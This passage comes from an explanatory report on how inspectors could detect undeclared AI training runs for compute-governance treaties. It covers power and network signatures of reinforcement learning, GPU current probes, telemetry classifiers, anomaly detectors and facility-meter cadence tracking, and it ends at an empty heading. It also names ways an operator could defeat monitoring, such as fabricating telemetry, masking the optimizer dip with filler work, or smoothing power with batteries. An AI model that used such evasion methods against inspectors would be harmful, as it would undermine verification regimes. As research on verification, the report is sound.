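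The chips therefore used about 90% of their power on work that Morrison and colleagues call "functionally identical" to large-scale inference. *Olmo 3* estimates that generation used about five times as much compute as learning, but the number of servers and the waiting time imply ten times as much.

The learning chips should still produce pulses in the total. If a waiting chip draws 100 watts, the averages imply that it draws 220 to 580 watts while working, so all 64 would add pulses of 8 to 31 kilowatts. A meter that covers only this job could detect them, but other work at a large site could hide them. The pulses may also shrink as operators save energy. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang, 2026) tested a program at Nvidia that adjusts the chips' clock speeds. In all four asynchronous tests, the program ended up slowing only the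 learning chips, which should make their pulses lower and longer.

When new weights arrive, the generating chips may all pause at the same point, as they do in the system described in *Motif 3* (2026). This should cause a short drop in power. In a method described by Sharma and colleagues, the chips then recompute the KV caches of unfinished answers with the new weights. This is the same work as prefill, so the drop should end in a burst of high power across all the generating chips. Motif 3 and Nemotron 3 Super keep the old caches, so they would not produce that burst.

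### Sending the new weights

At one byte per weight, a copy of Kimi K2 is about 1 TB, so updating all eight copies means delivering 8 TB, or about 31 GB to each chip. Some of that may not cross the network, because the same chips computed the new weights and already hold some of them.

In an asynchronous job, the learning chips have to send all the weights to the generating chips. *fabric-lib* (2025) reports that its software did this in 1.3 seconds for a model of Kimi K2's size, with 256 learning chips and 128 generating chips. If each copy of the model occupied 32 chips, the transfer would total 4 TB, and each generating chip would have received about 24 GB a second. Other software takes tens to hundreds of seconds, according to the same paper, so an inspector could see bursts of very different lengths.

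The weight transfers recur at every update. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes a run on 512 H200s that trained a model with 397 billion weights to operate a computer. The run made 1,000 updates in about five days, or one about every seven minutes. If the generating chips received new weights each time, the run made about 200 transfers a day, compared with one a month for a serving fleet that switched to a new model monthly.

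These transfers are regular but small compared with other traffic. At 31 GB every 7.2 minutes, a generating chip would receive an average of 72 MB a second, about 0.4% of the 18 GB a second of expert traffic calculated for a DeepSeek decode chip. Even during a 1.3-second burst, the rate would be about a third higher than that expert traffic. An inspector would have to look for the transfers' direction and schedule.

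When learning and generation run on separate machines, most of the traffic between them should flow from the learning machines to the generating machines. One of Kimi K2's steps produces 2 GB of rollouts at eight bytes per token, which is enough for the token's ID and probability. If separate machines did the learning, they would receive those 2 GB and send back 8 TB of weights. KV caches also travel one way, but full copies of the weights are the same size every time and should follow a period of gradient exchange among the machines that send them.

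Two engineering changes weaken this sign. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes a lossless method that cuts the data sent per update by a factor of up to about 100. For a trillion weights at two bytes each, 2 TB would shrink to 20 GB, about as much as the KV caches of three 100,000-token prompts in DeepSeek-V3. *Laminar* (2025) describes a way to spread the transfers over time. The learning chips pass weights to intermediaries in the servers' ordinary memory, and each generating machine can fetch them when it is ready. A tap would then show many separate transfers instead of one burst across the site.

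Some serving fleets also load weights often. A platform that hosts thousands of models may swap them throughout the day, and a replica reloads its weights after a fault. Those weights would normally come from storage and reach one replica at a time, at irregular intervals. In reinforcement learning, the weights come from chips that are training the model.

### What could still separate such a run from serving

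Developers have measured parts of these patterns with their own software and the chips' built-in counters. Any estimate of how well an inspector could recognize the patterns from outside is still an inference.

| Possible sign | Measured or reported by developers | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Recurring weight transfers | Size, duration and number of updates | A network tap can tell them from other traffic |
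| Learning chips that exchange gradients | Number of chips, share of time spent waiting | Their traffic stands out beside the generating chips' |
| Power that follows the training step | Average power by phase or group, partly estimated | The pattern is visible at a rack or site meter |
| Few outside users | No direct test | Rollouts add little traffic to the external link |

The learning chips are the most direct evidence of training because of their gradient traffic, but their share of the chips varies between jobs. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives capacities of up to 1,920 chips for learning and 8,576 for generation across twelve production jobs. Qwen-CUA divided its chips equally between the two, and *Thomson* (2026) lists 128 for learning and 80 for generation. In a job like Beam's, where the learning group may hold fewer than a fifth of the chips, an inspector who taps only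 a sample of servers could miss that group entirely.

The size of the learning group also doesn't determine how much computation a run has performed. Qwen-CUA's run used about 61,440 chip-hours. Even if every chip had worked at the useful speed assumed earlier for an H100 in training, the run would have performed about 9 × 10^22 FLOP. That total would fall between the draft treaty's two thresholds, so the run would need approval, although half of its chips only generated text.

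A lack of outside users is weaker evidence, because rollouts for mathematics and batch inference for the company's own use can both stay inside the building. Rollouts for agents can also create outside traffic, because agents need something to act on. Qwen-CUA kept up to 2,000 simulated computers running on separate cloud machines, which sent screenshots to the model and received its actions. If those machines were at another site, the traffic could resemble that of 2,000 customers with agents. Slow environments can also leave the chips waiting, so power could drop for reasons unrelated to users or learning. *RollArt* (2025) found that when environments timed out, resetting them took 78% of the rollout time.

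Serving and reinforcement learning can share machines. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a software library that handles both customer requests and rollouts, and *ROSE* (2026) proposes generating rollouts on chips that also serve users. At such a site, an inspector would find real customers, a daily cycle in usage and ordinary serving traffic. The main signs of training would be the separate group of chips that update the model and the new weights they keep sending to the serving machines.

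## Identifying the workload from the current in a GPU's supply cable

In a reinforcement learning run, the chips that update the model may be a small minority, and a rack or site meter combines their power with that of the chips generating text. A probe on one GPU's supply cable measures that chip alone, fast enough to distinguish the phases within a training step. Two teams tested such probes in 2026, and another tested the chips' own telemetry. All three measured real hardware, but only a single chip or server at a time.

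### 930 recordings from one H200

Gargiulo and Kulp measured the current into an H200 NVL, a version of Nvidia's H200 chip on a plug-in card. They clamped a Rogowski coil around the card's supply cable. The coil senses changes in the magnetic field around a wire, so it needs no electrical contact but can't measure a steady current. Theirs registers fluctuations from 34 cycles a second to 30 million. They took about 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time.

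The recordings cover 17 open language models with 4 to 21 billion weights. Each model ran inference ten times and each of three kinds of training ten times: full fine-tuning, low-rank adaptation (which trains a small set of added weights) and gradient accumulation (which sums the gradients of several batches before each update). That makes 510 recordings of training and 170 of inference. The other 250 recordings cover 25 non-AI workloads, mostly single routines, such as sorting or multiplying matrices, repeated in a loop.

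For inference, the chip repeatedly ran forward passes over 512-token texts, with the same batch size as in training. This resembles prefill, the serving phase closest to training. The recordings contain no decode, the phase in which a chatbot spends most of its time.

Gargiulo and Kulp reduce each recording to 30 numbers, called features. None depends on the absolute size of the signal, so the classifier can't distinguish workloads by how much current they draw. Twenty-two of the features describe the spectrum, which is how the signal's power is spread over slow and fast fluctuations. Fourteen of these give the share of power in successive frequency bands.

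The other eight describe the envelope, which is the strength of the fluctuations in successive two-millisecond frames. They include how regularly the envelope repeats, how often it repeats and how much of the time it is quiet. The coil can't detect a one-second training cycle directly, but the fast fluctuations are stronger in some phases of a step than in others, so their envelope rises and falls once per step.

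The classifier consists of two random forests, each a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer. The first detects whether a recording shows AI work, and if it does, the second classifies the work as training or inference. To test the classifier on unseen models, Gargiulo and Kulp divided the models into five groups, trained it on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this with each group as the test set. It classified about 97% of the 930 recordings correctly.

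Accuracy can flatter a classifier when one class is common, so they also report the macro-F1 score. For each class,

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

where P is the share of recordings given that label that really belong to the class, and R is the share of the class that the classifier finds. Macro-F1 is the average of F1 over the three classes. A classifier that always answered "training" would have reached 55% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.24. Theirs reached 0.955.

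### Why the optimizer update stands out

Inference has no backward pass or optimizer update, and the update is the easier of the two to recognize. During the forward and backward passes, the chip multiplies large matrices and the envelope stays fairly flat. During the update, the chip reads each weight with its gradient and the optimizer's stored numbers, makes a small change and writes the results back. Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory speed to limit the update, which would explain why the signal becomes quieter and shifts toward low frequencies.

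A rough calculation supports this. A common optimizer performs about a dozen operations per weight but moves 20 bytes or more to and from memory, so it performs less than one operation per byte. An H100 needs about 295 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy, so they would be almost idle during the update. Updating 8 billion weights at 20 bytes each would take about 50 milliseconds at an H100's memory speed.

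An event this short barely changes features calculated over five seconds if a recording contains only one. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore tested an additional rule that looks for the dip itself:

dip depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average of the envelope ÷ median of the envelope)

The rule labels a recording as training if the dip's depth exceeds a threshold (between 0.32 and 0.47, depending on the version) and more than half of the dip's power lies below 10,000 cycles a second. An idle chip also causes a dip, but its signal is mainly high-frequency noise and a tone at 500,000 cycles a second, so the frequency condition rejects it.

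Decode is also limited by memory speed, so it could resemble the update more than prefill does. The original classifier never had to tell the two apart. Kimpson later fitted forests of the same design to Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings and applied them to his own recordings, made with a different model. The version fitted to the ordinary recordings flagged all of the ordinary training, none of the decode and 2.4% of the prefill. Another version, fitted to more varied examples of training, flagged every window of prefill as training. Making a classifier more sensitive can therefore make it useless at a site that does a lot of prefill.

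The update may also be harder to catch in large training runs. Gargiulo and Kulp shortened some of the gradient-accumulation cycles so that every training recording contained at least one complete update. DeepSeek-V3's training step took 19.9 seconds, of which the update took 0.29 seconds, so a five-second recording started at random would contain a complete update only about 24% of the time. An inspector could record for longer or rely on other differences between training and inference.

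The length of the dip also depends on how much data the optimizer moves. At the 14 bytes per weight assumed earlier for a checkpoint, the H200's 141 GB of memory would hold the training state of a model with only about 10 billion weights. Gargiulo and Kulp fully fine-tuned larger models on one chip, so their setup must have stored less. A pretraining run may use a different optimizer, so its dip may not match those in their recordings.

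### Why slower sampling cost little

The classifier needed far fewer than ten million readings a second. Gargiulo and Kulp repeated the test using as few as one in every 256 readings.

| Readings per second | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8 million | 96.6% | 0.955 |
| 1.2 million | 95.8% | 0.944 |
| 153,000 | 94.9% | 0.930 |
| 76,000 | 92.1% | 0.901 |
| 38,000 | 94.6% | 0.928 |

Accuracy is higher at 38,000 readings a second than at 76,000, so differences of two or three percentage points may be partly chance. Frequencies above 20,000 cycles a second account for about 1.5% of the signal's power during the optimizer update and less than 0.5% in the other phases. The phases differ most clearly below 200 cycles a second, and even the slowest of these sampling rates captures those frequencies easily.

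The result means an inspector could use cheaper equipment at each chip. But 38,000 readings a second is still thousands of times faster than a rack meter that takes ten, so the result doesn't mean such a meter could identify the workload.

How an inspector processes the signal may matter as much as the sampling rate. Kimpson reanalyzed the same recordings at 200,000 readings a second, using 25 features instead of 30, and reached 90.8% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.891, below every result in the table.

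### The chip's own telemetry

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) showed that a classifier can work with just one reading a second if it has several kinds of data. They recorded nine signals from Nvidia's monitoring software, including power, temperature, memory use, clock speeds and traffic to and from the rest of the server. Their 1,404 runs covered nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, a data center chip newer than the H200. They trained models with up to 70 billion weights on servers with up to eight GPUs.

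A random forest classified each 30-second window as training or not, using 166 features such as the average and spread of each signal, how closely power matches its value some seconds earlier, and how memory use grows. It was 98.2% accurate, detecting 98.9% of the training windows with a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. Shortening the windows to five seconds reduced accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

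The false-alarm rate is still high for continuous monitoring. A day contains 2,880 separate 30-second windows, so a chip that never trained would trigger about 88 false alarms a day. If one window in a hundred contained training, only about a quarter of the alarms would be genuine. The false alarms might also come mostly from a few kinds of inference, in which case a site that specialized in one of them would have many more.

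Rahman and Tajdari also found that an inspector can't identify training just from how many operations a chip performs per byte it moves. On an H100, 101 of the 286 non-training configurations they tried fell within the range typical of training. Prefill in one number format matched training almost exactly. The classifier therefore needs data on how the signals change over time.

The method's accuracy on unfamiliar hardware depended on which GPUs it was trained on. When it was trained on one data center GPU and tested on another, accuracy was consistently above 90%. When it was trained on a consumer GPU and tested on a data center model, accuracy often fell below 50%. In another test, it was trained on eight of nine GPU models and tested on the one left out, with each model left out in turn. It identified ordinary workloads perfectly on eight of the nine. The exception was the B200, for which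 the paper gives an accuracy of 99.4% in one place and 99.8% in another.

This result makes Scher and Thiergart's worry about classifiers failing on foreign hardware seem less serious, but the test varied the chips more than the workloads. Many of the same workloads ran on several GPU models, so when the classifier was tested on a new chip, it had probably already been trained on the same workload from other chips. When Rahman and Tajdari instead tested unfamiliar workloads on familiar chips, accuracy was slightly lower, between 95.1% and 100%. A foreign data center would probably have both unfamiliar chips and unfamiliar software.

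### Why an inspector may not trust the readings

An operator that controls the software behind the telemetry can fabricate its readings, and a better classifier can't correct for false input. A foreign inspector faces this problem, but a cloud company checking its own customers doesn't, because it runs the monitoring software itself. Baker and colleagues likewise note that off-chip sensors for inferring computation would be unnecessary if one trusted the chip's counters.

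Rahman and Tajdari say their method needs three safeguards before it can be used against a hardware operator. The chip must protect the readings from tampering, a hardware key must sign them on their way to the inspector, and the server must verify the monitoring program when it starts. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that suitable protected readings and verified firmware don't exist yet. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) tries to avoid this problem by timing computations and memory access on the chip, but those measurements also have to run on hardware the operator owns.

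Power readings are incomplete even when no one has tampered with them. Nvidia's sensors produce a new value only about ten times a second, according to *PowerSensor3* (2025), and the software often returns an average. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) tested more than 70 GPUs and found that the sensor on the A100 and H100 samples only 25% of the time. It could therefore miss a 50-millisecond dip entirely.

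The GPU's own power readings can still be accurate on average. Rahman and Tajdari measured a desktop computer's power draw with an external meter and compared it with the GPU's readings. Across 13 ordinary workloads, power at the wall rose by 0.97 watts for each additional watt the GPU reported. An inspector could use a similar comparison to check telemetry for large errors, although the power drawn by the rest of the computer also varies and individual readings scattered by about 38 watts.

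An external probe removes the need to trust the operator's software but requires access to the hardware. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that inspectors would also have to protect the probe against tampering and probably keep staff on site. Disguising the workload lowers some detection rates with either kind of measurement.

### Learning only the declared work

Kimpson's method does not need examples of training. It follows Scher and Thiergart's proposal and checks a chip against a record of its permitted work. He measured a single H200 NVL for 23.4 hours with a coil like the one Gargiulo and Kulp used, taking about 200,000 readings a second. The model had only 168 million weights, and the declared work was decode, prefill and idling.

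His detector is an isolation forest. Each of its 500 trees keeps splitting recordings of the declared work at random values of random features. A window that resembles many others takes a lot of splits to separate from them, while an unusual one takes few. Its score is

2^(−h/c)

where h is the average number of splits needed to isolate the window and c is the number expected for a data set of that size. A score close to 1 means that the window is unlike the declared work.

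Kimpson set the alarm threshold at the score that 95% of windows stayed below in separate recordings of decode and idling. The monitor scores a new five-second window every second and raises an alarm when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

On the test day, the chip ran 192 training episodes, lasting from 5.1 seconds to four minutes, between periods of declared inference. Kimpson excluded four that the recordings cut short. The monitor detected the other 188, with a median delay of 3 seconds. In 47 of them, an alarm was already active when training began. He counted those as detected only in recordings where the monitor rarely flagged the inference between episodes.

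The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It spent less than half an hour on decode and no time on prefill. No false alarms occurred during decode, but that period was so short that the true rate during decode could be as high as 6.3 an hour. An inspector therefore can't tell from this test how often the monitor would raise false alarms at a busy serving site.

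An alarm also doesn't necessarily mean that the chip is training a model. When the chip ran undeclared non-AI work, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. It flagged a training run that discarded all its updates just as it flagged ordinary training. Kimpson compares such alarms to anomalies in nuclear inspections, which give the inspector a reason to investigate and may have an innocent explanation.

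### Gaps and errors in the record

The record has to include every kind of declared work, because the detector flags anything missing from it as a departure. When Kimpson left prefill out of the record, the monitor flagged all prefill. With only decode in the record, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the idle time. Such a monitor is useless, but the inspector can see that something is wrong and complete the record.

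A mistake in setting the threshold can be more dangerous because it causes no alarms. In one test, the detector learned only decode, but the recordings used to set the threshold also included idling. The unfamiliar idle windows scored high, which raised the threshold from 0.569 to 0.786. Training scored below the new threshold, so the monitor missed all 188 training episodes. It also raised no false alarms on decode or idling, so when no training was running it would have looked like a working monitor.

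The recording must also contain only permitted work. If training runs while the inspector is recording, the detector may learn it as normal or set its threshold too high, and then fail to flag later training. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording and afterwards run known training to check that the monitor flags it. This check would have exposed the faulty monitor with the raised threshold, which flagged only 0.17% of such training. The check works only if the known training resembles the declared work as closely as the training the inspector is worried about missing does.

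A single short recording isn't enough to fit a reliable detector. Kimpson fitted one to ten windows taken over about four minutes of decode, and it flagged 11% of the rest of the same run and 29% of decode from other days. With recordings from several days, the full detector flagged only 0.6% of decode on the test day. Even then, the scores overlapped slightly. Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, and windows with training or other undeclared work scored between 0.66 and 0.71.

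### From one chip to a data center

| | Gargiulo and Kulp | Rahman and Tajdari | Kimpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Supply current | Nine telemetry readings | Supply current |
| Hardware | One H200 | Nine GPU models, up to eight GPUs together | One H200 |
| Largest model trained | 21 billion weights | 70 billion weights | 168 million weights |
| Detector learns from | Labelled training, inference and non-AI work | Labelled training, inference and non-AI work | Declared work only |
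| Main result | 97% accuracy | 98.2% accuracy | 188 of 188 training episodes detected |

None of these tests included a training run spread over many servers. The synchronization pauses in such a run could help an inspector recognize it. Using telemetry from the eight-GPU servers, Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of training that used several GPUs. But serving a large model across many chips also involves repeated waiting, and when chips share the optimizer's work, each chip's update is shorter. A classifier fitted to isolated chips would need retraining on both workloads.

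These tests also used simpler serving than a public service with continuous batching, which mixes prefill and decode on one chip. Kimpson recorded the two phases separately, and Rahman and Tajdari say they didn't test serving many users at once. A company that serves dozens of models would have to declare far more than three kinds of work, and each addition might make training harder to distinguish from the declared work.

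Power smoothing could weaken the most useful part of the signature, the dip during the optimizer update that Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier recognizes. The update leaves a chip's arithmetic units mostly free, so a filler program like Meta's might run then and cover the dip. None of the three studies tested chips with smoothing turned on.

The GPU may also have no supply cable of its own to clamp. The H200 NVL is a separate card with its own cable, but in many servers built for large training runs, the GPUs draw power from a shared circuit board. An inspector would have to attach a probe to that board or measure several GPUs together, and Kimpson didn't test one probe on several GPUs.

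At Kimpson's sampling rate and two bytes per reading, a probe on every GPU would generate about 35 GB per chip each day, or 2.9 million GB a day for the 83,000 chips in Meta's cluster. A small processor beside each probe could calculate the features and send only those, which would reduce the data by a factor of thousands. Sending only the features might also make the probes more acceptable to operators, since researchers have used similar signals to work out the design of a neural network.

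At Kimpson's rate of one false alarm every 8.8 hours per chip, 10,000 chips would also produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. An inspector could ignore isolated alarms and wait for many chips to be flagged at once, as they should be in a large training run. But many chips would also be flagged at once if the operator updated the serving software everywhere on the same day and the new version no longer matched the record.

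Large training runs don't require a probe on every chip. If a job uses a share f of the chips and the inspector places n probes at random, the chance that at least one of them is on the job is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a job uses a tenth of a site's chips, 50 probes give a 99.5% chance that at least one probe will be on a chip running it, and on average five will be. If the job uses 1% of the chips, the chance is only 39%, and the inspector would need about 460 probes to raise it to 99%. The calculation assumes that the operator assigns jobs without regard to where the probes are. With a single meter for the whole site, the inspector wouldn't have to choose where to put probes, but Kimpson and colleagues have tested that approach only in simulation.

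Even a reliable label for each chip wouldn't show how much computation a training run had performed. The energy per operation depends on the number format and on where in the chip's memory the data are stored. An A100 can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit numbers. When Kimpson and colleagues measured these effects on A100s, the worst-case uncertainty in the amount of computation exceeded the most the chip could have performed in its declared format. It fell to 5.9% of that maximum under their strictest conditions, which include letting the inspector rerun the declared work. To check compliance with a limit set in FLOP, an inspector would therefore need the operator's declarations as well as the probes.

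## Detecting training with one power meter at the facility

A power meter on a data center's incoming supply can register thousands of chips pausing together, although it is too slow to register the optimizer update on a single chip. Kimpson and colleagues built a detector for the rhythm of those pauses, called the iteration cadence, but tested it only on simulated readings.

The simulation compares two versions of the same site, one where a large training run accounts for 90% of the AI workload's peak power and one where a serving operation does. Four small training jobs and four fine-tuning jobs share the remaining 10% in both versions. The detector has to tell the two versions apart from five minutes of readings.

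### The simulated training run

The model of training power comes from a study of grid stability. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, wanted to know whether AI data centers could set off oscillations across a whole region. They divide each training cycle into a high-power computing phase and a low-power synchronization phase. Cycle i lasts

T(i) = 1 ÷ (f × (1 + ξ(i)))

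where f is the run's cadence and ξ(i) is a random variation of about 10%. The cadence lies between 0.5 and 1.5 hertz (Hz, or cycles a second). The high-power phase takes up 55% to 80% of the cycle, and in the rest of it power is about 30% lower. A job that peaks at 100 megawatts with a cadence of 1 Hz would therefore draw about 100 megawatts for 0.7 seconds, fall to about 70 for 0.3 seconds, and repeat.

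Ko and Zhu took these values from published measurements. Grid monitoring reports had linked AI data centers to oscillations near 1 Hz, and the 30% drop comes from Patel and colleagues. It is close to the smallest drop Patel's team measured in fine-tuning, so the simulation doesn't make detection easier by assuming a large drop.

Ko and Zhu had no recordings from a large AI data center to check the whole model against. They judged that its output resembled published power traces, and researchers from Amazon's cloud division and Meta said it matched their experience. Ko and Zhu call the 90% share for one dominant job an educated estimate. That share suits a site built around a single giant training run, but the signal would weaken if several large jobs shared the meter.

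Kimpson and colleagues added a slow drift to the simulated cadence because an overheating chip or a congested network link can cut a job's throughput by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. The cadence wanders around its starting value, and each disturbance fades over about 50 cycles.

### The simulated serving operation

Ko and Zhu left inference out because they assumed it runs on separate, low-power sites. Kimpson and colleagues therefore wrote their own model of serving, which they have not checked against measurements. In this model, average power is half the peak. Decode adds random noise between 0.1 and 4 Hz, with a standard deviation of 40% of peak power. The noise grows and shrinks over several seconds as the mix of requests changes. Prefill adds pulses of a tenth of a second at random times, about every 12 seconds on average.

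The simulated noise is deliberately large, to make serving hard to tell from training. The model behaves like a single replica whose power fluctuates by about 80% of its average. A thousand independent replicas would together fluctuate by about 0.6%, by the calculation used for Azure. The simulated serving operation fluctuates more than the training run does in the frequency range that the detector searches. But training concentrates its fluctuation at one frequency, which appears as a narrow line in the spectrum, while serving spreads it across the range.

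A serving fleet with steadier, more realistic power use wouldn't necessarily make detection easier, because the small permitted jobs would stand out more. Each simulated fine-tuning job draws 1.25% of the site's peak power and drops by 80% when it pauses, a swing of 1% of the peak. The noisy serving model hides this swing, but a fleet whose power fluctuates by 0.6% might not. The detector's score depends on how far a line rises above its surroundings, not on how many megawatts it represents, so a small fine-tuning job could trigger an alarm meant for a large run. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that the detector would also find permitted training.

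### How the detector follows a moving line

The detector first subtracts the average power and cuts the five minutes into 36 overlapping frames, each 16 seconds long and starting 8 seconds after the one before. It then computes each frame's spectrum, which gives the strength of the fluctuation at each frequency. A 16-second frame can separate frequencies that are 1/16 = 0.0625 Hz apart. The detector searches the 23 frequency steps, or bins, between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.

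Next it divides the strength in each bin by the frame's median and takes the logarithm. The result, L, is zero for a bin of typical strength and about 3 for one 20 times as strong. Dividing by the median prevents a general rise in the site's power from looking like a line.

The last step is to choose one bin in every frame so that the choices form the best path through the five minutes. The score of that path is

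V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(k_j, j) − λ × Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)| ]

where N is the number of frames, k_j is the bin chosen in frame j, and λ is a penalty for each bin that the path moves between frames. Kimpson and colleagues set λ to 1. The first sum is high if the path stays on a strong line, and the second lowers the score if the path jumps around.

If a line with L = 3 moves by two bins and stays there, following it incurs a single penalty of 2 and adds 3 to the path's score in every later frame, so the best path follows it. If a random peak of the same strength appears two bins away for a single frame, moving there and back incurs a penalty of 4 and adds only 3, so the best path stays where it is.

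There are 23^36, or about 10^49, possible paths. The Viterbi algorithm, a form of dynamic programming, finds the best one without trying them all. For each bin in the second frame, the computer compares the 23 ways to arrive from the first frame and keeps only the best. It repeats this for each later frame, using the scores it has stored, and makes about 18,500 comparisons in total. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed this use of the algorithm from passive sonar and searches for gravitational waves.

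Even pure noise has a best path, because the algorithm can string together random peaks. One simulated serving trace scored 0.73. Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm threshold at about 0.91, and 99% of the traces without the large training run scored below that.

### Why a fixed-frequency test fails

Kimpson and colleagues compared the line tracker with a matched filter, a standard test for a cycle at a constant frequency. Their filter averages spectra from 51-second segments and compares the highest peak with the median. These segments are long enough to separate frequencies about 0.02 Hz apart, so a steady line falls in one bin and rises far above the rest. If the cadence wanders over 0.4 Hz, the line spreads across about 20 bins and none stands out.

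| Typical drift of the cadence | Detected by the line tracker | Detected by the matched filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% |
| 0.1 Hz | 100% | 59% |
| 0.4 Hz | 100% | 23% |
| 0.8 Hz | 99% | Not given |
| 1.5 Hz | 96% | Not given |

The percentages are shares of five-minute windows at a false-alarm rate of 1%. In each case, they come from 200 simulated traces with the large training run and 200 without it. With so few traces, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from a few tenths of a percent to about 3.5%.

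A second fixed-frequency test detected at most 3% of windows, even without drift, because it requires the cycle length to stay constant for the whole five minutes, and the length varies by 10% from one cycle to the next. Kimpson and colleagues also gave an idealized test the average spectra of both kinds of site, and it detected every trace. The readings therefore contain enough information to distinguish the two kinds of site in principle, and the tracker's detection rate is at most four percentage points below that of the idealized test.

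How much the tracker improves on a matched filter depends on how far real cadences drift. Llama 3's throughput varied by 1–2% over the day, which would move a cadence of 1 Hz by only 0.01 to 0.02 Hz. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* treats the length of a training step as stable throughout a run. If that is right, a matched filter would usually be enough, and the tracker would matter mainly when slow hardware or a busy network changed the job's speed. Neither paper measures the cadence of a real run over time.

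### How fast the meter must be

The tracker works if the meter takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. In the simulation, detection was close to 100% at 2 to 20 readings a second. It fell to 33% at one reading a second, and at one every two seconds the detector did no better than chance.

Averaging matters because it blends the high and low phases of a cycle. If a meter averages power over τ seconds before it reports a reading, the share of a swing at frequency f that remains is

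|sin(πfτ) ÷ (πfτ)|

For a 1 Hz swing and a 0.5-second averaging window, πfτ is π/2, or about 1.57. The sine of π/2 is 1, so the measured share of the swing is 1 ÷ 1.57, or 64%. A 30-megawatt swing would appear as 19 megawatts. A one-second window covers exactly one cycle, so the highs and lows cancel and the swing does not appear in the readings.

A meter that records energy for billing might average over 15 minutes, or 900 seconds. For a 1 Hz swing, πfτ is then about 2,830. The swing disappears at exactly 1 Hz, and at most 1/2,830 of it could remain at a nearby frequency, because a sine is never larger than 1. That is at most 11 kilowatts of the 30 megawatts, roughly the draw of one eight-chip server. A meter that reports every 15 minutes also can't show the true rate of any cycle shorter than half an hour. An inspector can use billing data to help estimate how much energy a site used, but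 not to detect a training cadence.

| Averaging window | Share left of a 0.5 Hz swing | Of a 1 Hz swing | Of a 1.5 Hz swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 99.6% | 98% | 96% |
| 0.5 seconds | 90% | 64% | 30% |
| 1 second | 64% | 0% | 21% |
| 15 minutes | At most 0.07% | At most 0.04% | At most 0.02% |

With power averaged over half a second and read 20 times a second, the tracker still detected 94% of training windows. With power averaged over one second, it detected 32%, perhaps because the averaging does not completely remove cadences near the ends of the range.

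The meter's accuracy matters much less than its speed. The simulated meter had random errors of about 0.5% of the average reading. At the frequencies the tracker searches, the fluctuations from serving had about 10,000 times the spectral power of this noise.

Some of the sensors operators already use, including Microsoft's row managers and Meta's rack sensors, are too slow to record a one-second cadence. An inspector therefore couldn't find one in the archived readings, even if the operator handed them over and the inspector trusted them.

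Many utilities use faster instruments on the grid, recorders that report 30 or 60 times a second (Cheerla 2026, *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*). Southern Company, a utility in the southeastern United States, limits the swings in a large customer's power to 10 megawatts between 0.1 and 5 Hz, and checks them in steps of 0.1 Hz. To enforce that limit, it has to measure the same frequencies that an inspector would check for signs of training.

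Another reason two readings a second is a bare minimum is that a meter at that rate can't show the true frequency of any cycle faster than 1 Hz. A cadence of 1.3 Hz, for example, appears as 0.7 Hz. The simulated results hold up because the tracker finds a line at the false frequency as easily as one at the true frequency. A meter with a filter that removes these false frequencies needs about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole search range.

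Without a filter, faster disturbances can also appear in the search range. Cheerla describes an oscillation of 14.7 to 14.8 Hz that the Virginia utility Dominion recorded for about two hours. The owner of a data center confirmed that the center's backup-power units had caused it. A meter taking two instantaneous readings a second would record this oscillation as a cycle at 0.7 to 0.8 Hz, and the tracker might raise an alarm. At 20 readings a second, it would appear at about 5.3 Hz, well outside the search range. A faster meter would avoid the problem and should cost little more for a whole site.

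Equipment between the chips and the meter can also weaken the line. When simulated equipment removed at least 90% of the swing around 1.0 to 1.2 Hz, the tracker detected only 45% to 63% of windows, but removing half of the swing made almost no difference. Partial smoothing may therefore leave the line detectable, because a filter like the one analyzed in *Designing Grid-Aware Dynamic Specifications for Large Data Center Loads* (2026) shrinks the swing without changing its frequency. A battery that flattened the load completely would remove the line from the readings of a meter on the incoming supply.

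### Training runs with longer steps

The search range of 0.3 to 1.7 Hz covers steps of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. Some of the largest known runs have longer steps. Scher and Thiergart used 6.2 seconds per step for Llama 3.1 405B, and DeepSeek measured 19.9 seconds for V3. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* uses a range of one to ten seconds per step for production jobs. Kimpson and colleagues state that they did not test runs outside their search range, so their detection rates don't apply to runs with these longer steps.

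The tracker might still detect some of them, because a cycle that switches abruptly between high and low power also produces lines at multiples of its frequency. For example, a 6.2-second step repeats at 0.16 Hz, and its second line, at 0.32 Hz, is just inside the search range. If the high-power phase takes up 80% of the step, the second line is 81% as strong as the first.

DeepSeek's training step is longer than a 16-second frame. A frame would have to last 318 seconds to hold as many cycles as a 16-second frame holds at a one-second cadence, and 36 overlapping frames would take about an hour and 40 minutes. That wouldn't matter for a run that lasts weeks, but a cluster of 1,000 chips can reach 10^22 FLOP in about seven hours, which would give the inspector time for only four such sets of frames. The detector would also have to search below 0.1 Hz, where changes in cooling power add noise.

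Reinforcement learning is even harder to detect with this method. Kimi K2's chips spent only about a tenth of their time learning from rollouts, so even if the learning phase had a clear cadence, most five-minute windows would contain none of it.

### From single windows to a whole run

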